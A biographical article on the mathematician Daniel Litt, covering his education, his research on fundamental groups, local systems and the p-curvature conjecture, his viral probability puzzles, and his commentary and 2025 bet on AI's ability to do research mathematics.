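# Daniel Litt: mathematician and commentator on AI in mathematics

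## Education, academic posts and field of study

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He works in number theory and in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. People outside those fields mostly know him from X, where he posts as @littmath. In March 2025 he made a bet there that AI would not be writing first-rate number theory papers on its own by 2030. He conceded in August 2026 and explained his reasons that month in a Be Giant interview, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

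Accounts of Litt's views on AI differ slightly. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduced him as someone people generally see as a skeptic of hype. In the podcast interview *Daniel Litt*, the hosts from Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, described him as "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic". That seems closer, since by February 2026 Litt was already writing that he expected to lose the bet. A month later he appeared on public radio in The World's *AI is rapidly changing math and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026).

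### Education and posts

Litt finished a BA at Harvard in 2010 and a PhD at Stanford in 2015, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Daniel Litt*, a page for past members. His main adviser at Stanford was Ravi Vakil, an algebraic geometer. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, and Søren Galatius, a topologist, also advised his thesis, Litt (2015), *Non-Abelian Lefschetz hyperplane theorems*. Their fields match his later research, which the University of Toronto's *Daniel Litt* describes as lying at the intersection of number theory, algebraic geometry and low-dimensional topology.

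After Stanford, he was a US National Science Foundation postdoctoral fellow at Columbia from 2015 to 2018. He spent 2018–19 as a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, funded by the Bell Companies Fellowship Fund. He was an assistant professor at the University of Georgia from 2019 to 2022, then moved to Toronto.

He holds the same rank, assistant professor, at Toronto. Interviewers often call him "professor", but the most recent notices, the Be Giant interview and Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), a conversation that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz posted on September 1, 2026, both give his title as assistant professor. That is usually the most junior professorial rank in North America, and it understates his standing among mathematicians, who had by then given him several of the honors open to someone at his stage.

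### Varieties, loops and monodromy

Four ideas run through nearly everything Litt has published, and none of them needs much background.

An *algebraic variety* is a shape defined by polynomial equations. For example, x² + y² = 1 defines a circle. Geometers usually let x and y be complex numbers, because then every polynomial has all its roots and the solutions form complete shapes. A complex number has two real coordinates, so a complex curve, which has one complex dimension, looks like a surface. With its points at infinity included, a smooth complex curve has the shape of a sphere or the surface of a doughnut with one or more holes. The number of holes is its *genus*.

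The *fundamental group* of a space describes its loops, which are paths that start and end at a chosen base point. Two loops count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without leaving the space. The product of two loops is the first followed by the second, and the inverse of a loop is the same loop traveled backward. On a sphere, every loop shrinks to a point, so the group is trivial. In the plane with the origin removed, loops can't cross the hole, so all that matters is how many times a loop winds around it, and the group is the integers. On a surface with two holes, loop a followed by loop b is in general a different element from b followed by a. Four loops a, b, c and d generate the group, subject to the single relation aba⁻¹b⁻¹cdc⁻¹d⁻¹ = 1.

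A relation like that is short, but it gives little idea of what the group is like. Matrices are easier to handle. A *representation* assigns to each loop γ an invertible matrix ρ(γ) in a way that preserves products, so ρ(γδ) = ρ(γ)ρ(δ). The size of the matrices is the *rank* of the representation.

*Monodromy* is the change an object undergoes when it travels around a loop and returns to its starting point. The standard simple example is the square root. The point z = e^(iθ) starts at 1 and moves counterclockwise around the unit circle, while its square root also starts at 1 and changes continuously. At angle θ the root is e^(iθ/2), so halfway around, z is −1 and the root is i. After a full turn z is back at 1, but the root is e^(iπ) = −1. The loop therefore multiplies the root by −1. A loop that winds n times multiplies it by (−1)ⁿ, and this rule is a representation of rank one.

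One can also follow both square roots of z at once. A loop around the origin swaps them, and the matrix for this swap has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. This gives a representation of rank two, which comes from a family of varieties. The variety above each nonzero z consists of the two solutions of w² = z, and carrying it around the origin exchanges these two points. Larger varieties behave the same way. A variety carried around a loop in a family comes back as the same variety, but with its cycles rearranged.

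Differential equations produce monodromy too. The square root solves f′ = f/(2z), and more generally a linear equation of order r has r independent solutions near any ordinary point. Following any of these solutions around a loop gives another solution, which must be a linear combination of the original r, and the coefficients form an r × r matrix. The solutions make up a *local system*, which carries the same information as a representation of the fundamental group. Much of Litt's best-known work concerns which local systems come from families of varieties, as the one for w² = z does.

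### The doctoral thesis

The thesis starts from a classical theorem about loops that goes back to Solomon Lefschetz. A hyperplane slice D of a smooth projective variety X has one dimension less than X (projective means roughly that X includes its points at infinity). If X has dimension at least three, D and X have the same fundamental group, so every loop in X can be deformed into D. Alexander Grothendieck later gave the theorem a purely algebraic form, using a version of the fundamental group built from finite groups. The theorem holds for all *ample divisors*, a class of subvarieties that behave like hyperplane slices.

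In *Non-Abelian Lefschetz Hyperplane Theorems* (2016), a paper that followed his thesis and shares its title, Litt pointed out that this theorem is about extending maps. For each finite group G there is a space BG such that maps into BG correspond to ways of sending loops to elements of G. D and X have the same loops, as measured by finite groups, if every map from D to BG extends to X in exactly one way. Litt found that other Lefschetz theorems, on cohomology and on line bundles, fit the same pattern with other spaces in place of BG, so he asked for which spaces Y every map from D to Y extends uniquely to X.

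His main theorem requires X to have dimension at least three, and Y to be smooth, with smaller dimension than D and a *nef* cotangent bundle. This positivity condition means that when the bundle is pulled back to any smooth projective curve that maps to Y, every quotient line bundle of the pullback has nonnegative degree. Curves of genus one or more satisfy it, but the sphere does not. If Y has the same dimension as D, the theorem still shows that a map has at most one extension, but an extension may not exist.

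The result is more striking when Y is a *moduli space*, a space whose points each represent a geometric object. A map from D to the moduli space of genus-g curves amounts to a family of such curves, one for each point of D. The theorem then shows that any family of smooth curves of genus g ≥ 2 over D extends uniquely to a family over all of X, provided X has dimension at least 3g − 1, which is five for curves of genus two. This bound comes from the condition that the moduli space, which has dimension 3g − 3, must have smaller dimension than D.

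Litt built on a line of work that Andrew Sommese began in 1976. Sommese had proved an extension theorem for a smooth ample divisor D in a variety X of dimension at least four, and treated it as an obstacle to a given variety being an ample divisor in any other. Litt instead read it as a positive statement about maps. He also wanted to drop the assumptions about D, which took most of the effort.

The proof extends a map from D first to infinitesimal thickenings of D, then to an open region around it, and finally to the whole of X. Extending it to the thickenings is the hard part. At each thickening there is a vector space of possible obstructions, and the map is sure to extend if that space is zero. When D is smooth and defined over the complex numbers, a theorem of Joseph Le Potier can show that the space is zero. When D has singular points, such as corners or places where it crosses itself,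 Litt works modulo a prime p instead of over the complex numbers.

This move comes from number theory. Modulo p, the operation x ↦ xᵖ, called Frobenius, respects addition as well as multiplication, because p divides every cross term in the expansion of (x + y)ᵖ. The complex numbers have no counterpart to it. Litt showed that a map from D extends once it is composed with Frobenius enough times. He then used the smoothness of X to show that the original map also extends, and from this deduced the result over the complex numbers. He credited suggestions from Bhargav Bhatt and earlier work by Donu Arapura for much of the idea. He acknowledged that he could not find one theorem that covered every known Lefschetz result, and that his techniques do not recover the one for étale cohomology, an algebraic form of cohomology, above degree one.

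### Prizes and grants

Litt won a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists in the United States and Canada, in February 2024. The University of Toronto mathematics department's announcement, *Daniel Litt has been awarded a Sloan Research Fellowship* (2024), described him as emerging as the world leader in proving classical results with modern algebraic geometry. This praise carries less weight because it came from his own department. More concretely, the announcement credited him with seven new papers in the preceding year and the resolution of two classical questions.

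The Canadian Mathematical Society awarded Litt the Cathleen Synge Morawetz Prize on March 11, 2025, two days after he began the thread on X that led to the bet. The prize is for an outstanding research publication, and in 2025 it covered algebra, number theory and algebraic geometry. The society's *Dr. Daniel Litt to receive the 2025 Cathleen Synge Morawetz Prize* (2025) cites three papers on local systems on surfaces, two with Aaron Landesman and one with Landesman and Yeuk Hay Joshua Lam. One of them had appeared the year before in *Annals of Mathematics*, the journal that Litt and his opponent chose as the standard AI had to meet in the bet.

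The Canadian Mathematical Society's stated reasons are partly about results. Litt and his coauthors had shown that on large and complicated surfaces far fewer local systems come from geometry than mathematicians had expected. The nominator quoted by the society cared more about method, and was impressed that the papers used Hodge theory to make progress on old problems from pure topology, or even from the theory of discrete groups. Hodge theory studies the extra structure that complex geometry puts on a variety's cohomology. The nominator argued that a new idea about which tools suit which problems can have more influence than a new theorem. By then Litt had published nearly 30 articles and given close to 150 invited talks.

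He also holds an Ontario Early Researcher Award. The university mentions it, without saying why he received it, in Rasul (2025), *Daniel Litt named to the 2026 Class of Fellows*, which announced that the American Mathematical Society had made him a fellow. Vakil, his former adviser, was the society's president at the time. On his website, Litt also lists a grant from NSERC, Canada's federal funder of science, for "Anabelian methods in arithmetic and algebraic geometry". Anabelian geometry grew out of Grothendieck's proposal that, for certain varieties, the fundamental group with its arithmetic structure should determine the variety.

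### Number theory and complex varieties

Litt describes most of his work as using arithmetic techniques to study classical questions, for example about complex algebraic varieties. His thesis did this using Frobenius. Much of his later work uses Galois symmetries, another tool from number theory. The example of roots around the origin shows how these symmetries relate to loops.

A Galois symmetry rearranges the algebraic numbers (the roots of polynomials with rational coefficients) while preserving addition and multiplication. Examples include complex conjugation and a symmetry that exchanges √2 and −√2. If the equations of a variety have rational coefficients, these symmetries send solutions to solutions. They also act on the variety's loops, at least to the extent that the loops can be distinguished using finite groups.

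A loop around zero multiplies the cube root of z by ω = e^(2πi/3). Complex conjugation sends ω to ω⁻¹, so it reverses the loop. You can see this by reflecting the plane in the real axis, which makes a counterclockwise loop run clockwise. Other Galois symmetries have no such picture. For example, one sends a fifth root of unity ζ to ζ², so it turns the loop into something that has the same effect on fifth roots as winding around zero twice, which no continuous motion of the plane can do.

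The fundamental group of a variety over the rational numbers therefore has many symmetries that a topologist could not see from the complex shape alone, and representations that come from geometry must be compatible with them. Litt was working on these symmetries at the Institute for Advanced Study in 2018–19, with possible applications to Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, and to the geometric torsion conjecture, which concerns points of finite order in families of abelian varieties. In late 2025, according to his website, he was still thinking about the arithmetic structures on the fundamental group and how they relate to the geometry of the variety.

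## Research on fundamental groups and their representations

Most representations of a fundamental group do not come from families of varieties. For the plane with the origin removed, a rank-one representation sends the loop around the origin to a number λ, which can be any nonzero number. The roots of z give the values of λ that are roots of unity, such as −1 for the square root. Other values, such as λ = 2, do not come from any family of varieties.

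In *Motives, mapping class groups, and monodromy*, a survey of the area, Litt (2024) described the underlying question as how the geometry of a variety shows up in its fundamental group and in that group's representations. A representation *comes from geometry* if it is a piece of the monodromy on the cohomology of a family of varieties. For most spaces nobody has a complete list of these representations, and there are far too many families to search, so Litt looks for tests that apply to the representation directly. Many of these tests use symmetries of the fundamental group. Each symmetry turns one representation into another, and the tests depend on whether applying all the symmetries to a representation produces finitely or infinitely many representations.

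### Arithmetic representations

The equations for a family of varieties over a variety X have finitely many coefficients, so some finitely generated field k contains them all. Galois symmetries that fix k don't change the family, so they don't change its monodromy representation either. In *Arithmetic representations of fundamental groups I*, Litt (2017) used this to define *arithmetic* representations, which include every representation that comes from geometry. The loops on X, as far as finite covers can distinguish them, form the *geometric étale fundamental group*. The étale fundamental group of X over k is larger because it also includes the Galois symmetries that fix k. A representation of the geometric group is arithmetic if, perhaps after a finite enlargement of k, it extends to the larger group or is a piece (a subquotient) of a representation that does.

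The matrices here have ℓ-adic entries, where ℓ is a prime. An ℓ-adic integer is a consistent choice of remainders modulo ℓ, ℓ², ℓ³ and so on, and two of them are close if they agree modulo a high power of ℓ. The main theorem concerns a normal, geometrically connected variety X over a finitely generated field of characteristic zero. It says there is a number N, depending only on X and ℓ, such that any arithmetic representation by n × n matrices of ℓ-adic integers is unipotent if it is trivial modulo ℓᴺ. *Unipotent* means that in a suitable basis every matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. A semisimple representation, one that splits into irreducible pieces, is unipotent only if it is trivial, so a nontrivial semisimple representation from geometry can't be too close to the trivial one.

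This is false without the arithmetic condition, even in rank one. For every positive integer M, the representation of the punctured plane's fundamental group that sends the loop around the puncture to 1 + ℓᴹ is trivial modulo ℓᴹ but not trivial.

The number N does not depend on n, which Litt believed no one had expected. Earlier work on the geometric torsion conjecture had bounded the torsion in a nonconstant family of abelian varieties, but those bounds grew at least quadratically with the dimension of the varieties. Litt's bound is the same in every dimension, but it depends on more details of X. For a sphere with punctures, it can depend on where the punctures are, and an example in the paper shows that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

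The proof uses one carefully chosen Galois symmetry σ. Litt builds an algebra out of the loops and filters it into layers, and σ multiplies the ith layer by αⁱ, where α is an ℓ-adic number that is not a root of unity. If a representation is close enough to trivial, it extends to a version of this algebra in which the eigenvectors of σ span a dense subspace. If it is also arithmetic, some power of σ acts compatibly on the n × n matrices. These matrices form a finite-dimensional space, so the action has only finitely many eigenvalues. Since the powers of α never repeat, all the deep layers must map to zero, which forces the representation to be unipotent.

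*Arithmetic representations of fundamental groups II* (Litt, 2018) proves a finiteness theorem for a curve over a finitely generated field of any characteristic other than ℓ. Given a representation ρ̄ by n × n matrices over a finite field of characteristic ℓ, and a real number c with 0 < c ≤ 1, only finitely many semisimple arithmetic representations with entries in the completed algebraic closure of the ℓ-adic numbers have the same traces as ρ̄ modulo ℓᶜ. In characteristic zero, it follows that for each n and each finite extension L of the ℓ-adic numbers, only finitely many semisimple n × n representations over L are arithmetic.

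L has to be a finite extension of the ℓ-adic numbers, as the example of the punctured plane shows. Its rank-one arithmetic representations correspond to the roots of unity, and a finite extension contains only finitely many of these, while the algebraic closure contains infinitely many. Pierre Deligne proved a similar finiteness theorem in 1987 for representations with rational entries. Litt uses a theorem of Laurent Lafforgue to show that semisimple arithmetic representations never have entries transcendental over the ℓ-adic numbers. If infinitely many of them had the same traces modulo ℓᶜ, they would lie in a positive-dimensional space of representations fixed by a single Galois group, and such a space contains transcendental points.

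### Canonical representations of surface groups

With Aaron Landesman, Litt proved theorems of this kind for topological symmetries instead of Galois ones. The *mapping class group* of a surface consists of its orientation-preserving homeomorphisms to itself, with two treated as the same if one deforms continuously into the other. The basic examples are Dehn twists, which cut the surface along a closed curve, give one edge a full turn and glue it back. Any loop that crosses the curve then picks up an extra trip around it. If loops a and b cross once, a twist along a fixes a and sends b to ba, so it replaces ρ(b) with ρ(b)ρ(a) in a representation ρ.

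*Canonical representations of surface groups* (Landesman and Litt, 2023), published in *Annals of Mathematics* in 2024, proves that if a rank r representation of the fundamental group of a surface of genus g, with any number of punctures, has finite orbit and r < √(g+1), then its image is finite. Finite orbit means that the mapping class group turns the representation into only finitely many others, up to a change of basis. Landesman and Litt think of these representations as the canonical ones, because any representation constructed without singling out a particular curve on the surface has finite orbit.

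When g = 8 the bound is √9 = 3, so the theorem covers ranks one and two. Rank one can be checked by hand. On a closed surface of genus eight, a rank-one representation assigns a nonzero number to each of 16 generators, say x to a and y to b. Twisting repeatedly along a changes y to yx, yx², yx³ and so on, and this list is finite only if x is a root of unity. The same holds for the other generators, so the image is finite. This argument fails in rank two because matrices need not commute, but earlier authors had already settled most of that case. The main new results begin at rank three, which requires genus nine or more.

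Landesman and Litt don't think √(g+1) is the best possible bound. There are representations of rank 2g + 1 with finite orbit and infinite image, so at genus eight the statement fails at rank 17, and the theorem doesn't cover ranks 3 to 16. The theorem answers a question of Junho Peter Whang, who had asked whether finite orbit implies finite image when the genus is large compared with the rank.

The fundamental group of the moduli space of curves is essentially the mapping class group, so Landesman and Litt can use algebraic geometry in their proof. They extend an irreducible representation with finite orbit, up to scalars, from one curve to a family containing nearly all curves of its genus. They then work through three cases.

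Landesman and Litt begin with unitary representations, which preserve lengths. They use their own vanishing theorem to show that the extended representation is rigid, meaning it has no nontrivial deformations. Recent theorems of Hélène Esnault and Michael Groechenig, and of Christian Klevdal and Stefan Patrikis, then imply that its matrices can have algebraic integers as entries. Each embedding of those integers in the complex numbers gives another representation, and Landesman and Litt show that all of these are unitary too. Length-preserving matrices form a compact set and the integral ones are discrete, so only finitely many matrices are both length-preserving and integral. For example, only four rotations of the plane have matrices with integer entries.

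The argument for the other semisimple representations uses *non-abelian Hodge theory*, which translates representations into vector bundles with extra structure, called Higgs bundles. Carlos Simpson used this theory to deform any semisimple representation into one with the kind of Hodge structure that the cohomology of a family has. At low rank, the deformed representation is unitary on each curve, so it has finite image there. The vanishing theorem shows that the deformation did not change the representation on any of these curves, so the original representation had finite image as well.

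The remaining representations don't split into irreducible pieces. If one of these had low rank and finite orbit, some finite cover of the surface would have a small space of cohomology classes preserved by a large part of the mapping class group. Landesman and Litt rule this out using their results on the Putman–Wieland conjecture. Esnault found a substantial gap in the original argument and helped repair it.

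The theorem also has a consequence, involving no geometry, for lists of 2g invertible r × r matrices with r < √(g+1). A list can be changed by reordering the matrices, inverting the first, or multiplying the first by the second. If repeating these moves produces only finitely many lists, up to a change of basis, then the matrices generate a finite group. Landesman and Litt would like to see a proof as elementary as the statement.

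Their companion paper in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, *Geometric local systems on very general curves and isomonodromy*, is about geometric origin. As Litt summarizes it, a local system from geometry on a suitably general curve of genus g must have rank at least 2√(g+1), unless its monodromy is finite. For genus eight, that minimum is six. The method is *isomonodromy*, which means varying the curve while keeping the monodromy constant and tracking how the associated vector bundle changes. The first two cases of the *Annals* proof use the companion paper's result on low-rank unitarity.

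### Covers of surfaces

The Putman–Wieland conjecture is about finite covers of a surface of genus g, where g is at least two. A finite-index subgroup of the mapping class group (of the surface with one extra marked point) acts on the homology of the cover, which records loops without regard to the order in which one travels them. Andrew Putman and Ben Wieland conjectured in 2013 that every nonzero homology class has an infinite orbit under this action. Landesman and Litt proved this when the symmetry group of the cover has fewer than g² elements.

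They used the same ideas to solve a problem that David Prill posed in the late 1970s. For every curve Y of genus two, they constructed a cover X of degree 36, with 36 points above each point of Y. For each of these sets of 36 points, X has a nonconstant function whose poles are all simple and lie in that set. X has genus 37, and a typical set of 36 points on a curve of that genus has no such function.

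The full Putman–Wieland conjecture is false. Vladimir Marković found a counterexample in genus two, and in October 2026 *The rational homology of quotients of the curve complex* (2026) still listed every higher genus as open. The next month, Fu gave a counterexample in genus three, a cover of degree 81 and genus 163, in *On the (in)finiteness of fixed characters in genus 3* (2026). The counterexample grew out of exchanges with an AI assistant that began with a question from Fu. It doesn't contradict Landesman and Litt's theorem, which in genus three applies only to groups with fewer than nine elements. The smallest symmetric cover Fu describes has a group with 3⁷ = 2187 elements.

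Fu's construction also refutes a conjecture from Litt's 2024 survey, at least in genus three. Litt had predicted that a fixed finite-index subgroup of the mapping class group fixes only finitely many irreducible representations of each rank, and that their matrices can be written with algebraic integer entries. Fu found a single such subgroup that fixes a continuous family of rank-81 representations, one for each nonzero number t. In this family, a certain loop has trace 9(t + 1/t + 1)². At t = 2 the representation is irreducible and the trace is 9 × (7/2)² = 441/4, which is not an algebraic integer, so both predictions fail. Mao Sheng and Zhaofeng Yu have proved finiteness for ranks up to g + 1, where g is the genus, which means up to rank four in genus three. The Putman–Wieland conjecture is still open for genus four and above.

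### Finite orbits on the sphere

For a sphere, g = 0 and the bound √(g+1) is one, so the *Annals* theorem gives no information. But this is the oldest case, and one can describe it entirely with matrices. A representation for a sphere with n punctures is a list of n matrices A₁, …, Aₙ whose product is the identity. A braid move replaces two neighbors A and B with ABA⁻¹ and A, which leaves the product unchanged.

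Litt illustrates this with an equation that Andrei Markoff studied in the 19th century, x² + y² + z² = 3xyz. Its complex solutions correspond to certain lists of four 2 × 2 matrices. Up to finite index, the braid moves amount to replacing x by 3yz − x and making the analogous replacements for y and z. From (1, 1, 1), these moves lead to (2, 1, 1), then (2, 5, 1), and infinitely many other solutions, but they leave (0, 0, 0) fixed. For four punctures and 2 × 2 matrices, finite orbits correspond to algebraic solutions of the Painlevé VI differential equation, which mathematicians took decades to classify.

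Litt, Joshua Lam and Landesman classified finite orbits of lists of 2 × 2 matrices of determinant one for any number of punctures. Their theorem requires at least one of the Aᵢ to have infinite order and the representation to be Zariski-dense, meaning that its matrices satisfy no common polynomial equation beyond having determinant one. According to Litt, every such representation either is a pullback of a standard type or is obtained by *middle convolution* from a finite group generated by complex reflections. Middle convolution, due to Nicholas Katz, is a reversible operation that can change the rank of a representation.

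### The p-curvature conjecture

Litt has called the p-curvature conjecture a "white whale". Alexander Grothendieck and Katz proposed it as a way to tell from arithmetic whether a linear differential equation has only algebraic solutions. The *p-curvature* is an invariant of the equation modulo a prime p, and it vanishes exactly when the equation has a full set of solutions modulo p. Conjecturally, if it vanishes for all but finitely many p, then every solution is algebraic and the monodromy is therefore finite; the converse is known.

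The equation f′ = af/z, with solution zᵃ, illustrates this. Modulo p, zᵐ is a solution if m is an integer congruent to a. If a = 1/2 and p = 7, then m = 4 works because 2 × 4 = 8 ≡ 1. Such an m exists for every odd prime, and the monodromy is indeed finite. If a = √2, then m = 3 works modulo 7 because 3² = 9 ≡ 2, but no m works modulo 5 because no integer has a square congruent to 2. The p-curvature vanishes for only about half of all primes, and the monodromy is infinite.

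Katz proved the conjecture in 1972 for the equations that describe how the cohomology of a family varies. For these equations, it is enough that the p-curvature vanishes for infinitely many p. This is not enough in general, as the example of √2 shows.

Brian Lawrence and Litt connected the conjecture with mapping class groups. They showed that if a representation of a surface group has a finite mapping class group orbit, and so does its restriction to every finite cover of the surface, then its image is finite. Because vanishing p-curvature carries over to finite covers, showing that it implies a finite orbit would prove the conjecture. This turns a question about differential equations into one about isomonodromy.

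In a 2025 paper, Lam and Litt conjectured a version that also applies to nonlinear equations. It uses the primes in the denominators of a solution's Taylor coefficients at a nonsingular point. For example, the series for √(1+z) has only powers of 2 in its denominators, while log(1+z) = z − z²/2 + z³/3 − … involves every prime, and only the first function is algebraic. Lam and Litt proved the conjecture for many equations from geometry.

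In *p-Curvature and Non-Abelian Cohomology* (2026), Lam and Litt proved an analogue of Katz's theorem in which the space of all rank-r representations replaces cohomology. For a family of smooth projective varieties, if the p-curvature of the isomonodromy equations on this space vanishes for infinitely many p, then the monodromy of the family acts on the representations with integral traces in only finitely many ways. The proof follows Katz's step by step, but Lam and Litt had to build missing counterparts to several of his tools. For families of curves, or in rank two, they proved the result for all representations, not just integral ones.

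None of this settles the original conjecture. *The Grothendieck-Katz Conjecture for privileged local systems* (June 2026) proved it for one special class of local systems, but *p-curvature in non-commutative Hodge theory and the Kontsevich-Soibelman operad* (September 2026) still called the conjecture "wildly open".

### Local systems with monodromy group E₆

Most of these theorems restrict what can come from geometry. Litt's 2026 paper with Thomas Krämer and Marco Maculan instead constructs something new. The *algebraic monodromy group* of a local system is the smallest group that contains all its monodromy matrices and can be defined by polynomial equations. The simple groups consist of familiar families, such as the orthogonal and symplectic groups, and the five exceptional groups G₂, F₄, E₆, E₇ and E₈. Constructions from curves and abelian varieties usually give only the familiar kinds.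 Other mathematicians had found local systems from geometry for the other four exceptional groups, but not for E₆.

Krämer, Litt and Maculan (2026), in *E6-local systems from cubic threefolds*, found infinitely many E₆-local systems. A cubic threefold is the set of solutions of one cubic equation in four-dimensional projective space, and the lines it contains form a surface. For a rank-one local system of finite order n on this surface, the middle cohomology with coefficients in that system has dimension 27, the size of the smallest nontrivial representations of E₆. As the threefold varies, this cohomology undergoes monodromy, and if n is large enough, the identity component of the algebraic monodromy group is exactly E₆. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, but n can't be 2, because the 27-dimensional representation would then be equivalent to its dual up to a rank-one twist,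 which isn't true for E₆.

Earlier results implied that the connected group lies inside E₆, so the hard part was to show that it is all of E₆. Krämer and colleagues show that one can recover the rank-one local system from how the Hodge structure changes as the threefold varies, which lets them rule out each maximal semisimple subgroup of E₆. They produced two of the proofs in the final version with help from Google DeepMind systems, Aletheia for one and Gemini Deep Think for the other.

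## From probability puzzles to commentary on AI

Litt began posting about mathematics on Twitter, now X, in 2020, when the pandemic had left him lonely. He won a large audience with puzzles about probability, a field in which he considers himself an amateur. He had been going to talks on the subject and asking himself simple questions about coins and urns. When an answer surprised him, he turned the question into a puzzle.

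### The urn puzzle

On January 29, 2024, Litt asked his followers to imagine an urn of 100 balls, some red and some green. Someone chose the number of red balls by picking a number from 0 to 100 out of a hat, so each number was equally likely. You take out a ball without looking, and it is red. If you take out another, is it more likely to be red or green, or are the two equally likely?

Tens of thousands of people voted, but only about 22% chose the right answer, red, according to Quanta Magazine's *Perplexing the Web, One Probability Puzzle at a Time* (2024). Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right about 33% of the time.

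The probability of red is 2/3. George Lowther, who replied to the post, found a way to see this with almost no calculation. In his argument, you line up 101 balls and pick one at random as a marker. You color every ball to its left green and every ball to its right red, then throw the marker away. This leaves 100 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, as in the puzzle.

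In the puzzle, the first ball you draw is red, so it lay to the right of the marker. The second ball lay to the left of the marker, between the marker and the first ball, or to the right of the first ball. These three cases are equally likely because you picked all three balls at random, which makes every left-to-right order of them equally likely. The second ball is green only if it lay to the left of the marker, so it is red with probability 2/3.

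In *Daniel Litt's Probability Puzzle*, Paterson and Stinson (2024) made the symmetry step rigorous. The marker and the drawn red ball divide the other 99 balls into three stretches, averaging 33 balls each. Two of the stretches are red, so the next ball is red with probability 66/99, or 2/3. Paterson and Stinson also showed that the tempting wrong answer of 1/2 comes from assuming that every urn with at least one red ball is still equally likely after the draw. An urn with 80 red balls is four times as likely to produce a red ball as one with 20, so drawing a red ball makes urns with more red balls more likely.

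The answer is the same for any number of balls from two up. The two-ball version is a classic puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. In it, the urn is equally likely to hold two green balls, one of each color, or two red balls. You could have drawn any of three red balls across these urns, and two of them are paired with another red ball.

The answer depends on how someone filled the urn. If they flipped a coin to decide the color of each ball, the first draw gives no information about the next, and the colors are equally likely. If they always put in 50 of each, green is slightly more likely, because 50 of the remaining 99 balls are green. Litt then wrote a series of urn puzzles, each designed to defeat a rule of thumb that someone had proposed for an earlier one. He told Quanta Magazine that many people would not accept a mathematical argument but found a simulation persuasive.

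### Alice, Bob and 100 coin flips

Litt's favorite of his puzzles, which he posted on March 16, 2024, is about 100 flips of a fair coin. Alice gets a point each time a head follows a head (HH), and Bob gets one each time a tail follows a head (HT). In the sequence THHHT, for example, Alice gets two points and Bob gets one. Who is more likely to win?

The post had 1.2 million views by the end of August, according to Grimmett's *Alice and Bob on X* (2024). Of the 51,588 people who voted, 42.8% thought the players were equally likely to win, 26.3% chose Alice and 10.2% chose Bob, the correct answer. The remaining fifth may have picked an option for people who only wanted to see the results.

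Alice and Bob do have the same expected score, since any two neighboring flips are HH with probability 1/4 and HT with probability 1/4. But this doesn't give them the same chance of winning, as one can see from a game of only three flips:

| Flips | Alice's points | Bob's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 0 | Alice |
| HHT | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| HTH | 0 | 1 | Bob |
| HTT | 0 | 1 | Bob |
| THH | 1 | 0 | Alice |
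| THT | 0 | 1 | Bob |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Each player scores four points in total over the eight equally likely sequences, so each averages half a point per game. Yet Bob wins three sequences, Alice wins two, and three are ties. Two of Alice's points come from a single win, HHH. Bob can't score twice in three flips, so his four points come from four different sequences.

In a longer game Alice's points cluster in the same way. During a run of heads she scores on every flip after the first, so she can score up to 99 points in 100 flips. Bob needs a new head and a new tail for each point, so he can't score more than 50. Alice therefore tends to win by wider margins, and since the average scores are equal, she wins less often. Litt gave this explanation himself, but he wasn't convinced that it would hold for every variant of the puzzle, and he didn't know a proof that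 captured it. He described his own proof as "a nasty, zero-intuition argument".

Grimmett's proof gives a firmer reason, based on how long each player stays ahead. Suppose the scores are level and the last flip was a head. The next flip puts Alice ahead if it is a head and Bob ahead if it is a tail. If Bob is ahead, Alice draws level by scoring HH, so the last flip is again a head and the next flip puts someone ahead. If Alice is ahead, Bob draws level by scoring HT, so the last flip is a tail and nobody can score until after another head has come up.

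This wait shortens Alice's time in the lead. Grimmett shows that reading one of Bob's leads backward gives one of Alice's leads plus the wait that follows it. For example, HTHH read backward is HHTH. Bob is ahead after the second and third flips of HTHH, while Alice is ahead only after the second flip of HHTH. A sequence and its reverse are equally likely, so in a game of three or more flips, Bob is more likely than Alice to be ahead at the end.

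Bob's advantage is small. When the number of flips n is large, his chance of winning exceeds Alice's by about 1/(2√(πn)). At 100 flips, Bob wins about 48.6% of games and Alice 45.8%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points.

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers, had already written software that could analyze such games. Segert (2024) then proved in *A proof that HT is more likely to outnumber HH* that Bob is the favorite for three or more flips. He defined a power series whose coefficients are the differences between the players' chances, found a formula for the series and showed that the coefficients are positive from the third onward.

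In *The Generalized Alice HH vs Bob HT Problem* (2025), Janson, Nica and Segert let Alice and Bob choose any two strings of the same length, in any alphabet. Apart from a few degenerate cases, the player whose string overlaps itself more is less likely to win a long game. To measure the overlap of a string of ℓ coin flips, find each k smaller than ℓ for which the last k flips match the first k, and add up the values of 2^(k−ℓ). HH has an overlap of 1/2 and HT has none. Among strings of three flips, HHH has an overlap of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 and HTH has 1/4, so HTH has the advantage. This largely vindicates the explanation that Litt had been unsure about, because a string that overlaps itself can reappear almost at once, which makes its points come in clusters.

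Many of the people who worked on the puzzle were not professional mathematicians. Litt was delighted that *Magic: The Gathering* experts and internet comedians found beautiful solutions to problems he considered difficult, and said it made him want to work on more concrete questions. ChatGPT gave the two most popular wrong answers in the poll. When Grimmett first tried it, it answered that Alice was favored because her points cluster, and by August 2024 it answered that the game was fair.

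### Posts about AI

By early 2025 Litt was using the same account to comment on AI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted two of the posts on a blog about software and AI. In the February post, Litt argued that a source can be useful without being reliable, since a colleague's first answer to a hard question is often partly wrong but you can work together towards a correct one. He found OpenAI's o3-mini-high useful in this way too, though "orders of magnitude" less so than an expert colleague. The thread that led to his bet followed in March.

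In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In the other post that Willison quoted, Litt called this "obviously immensely impressive" but denied that it meant mathematics was solved, or that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly near. His main argument was that contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought that AI faced many of the same obstacles in research as in other jobs, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

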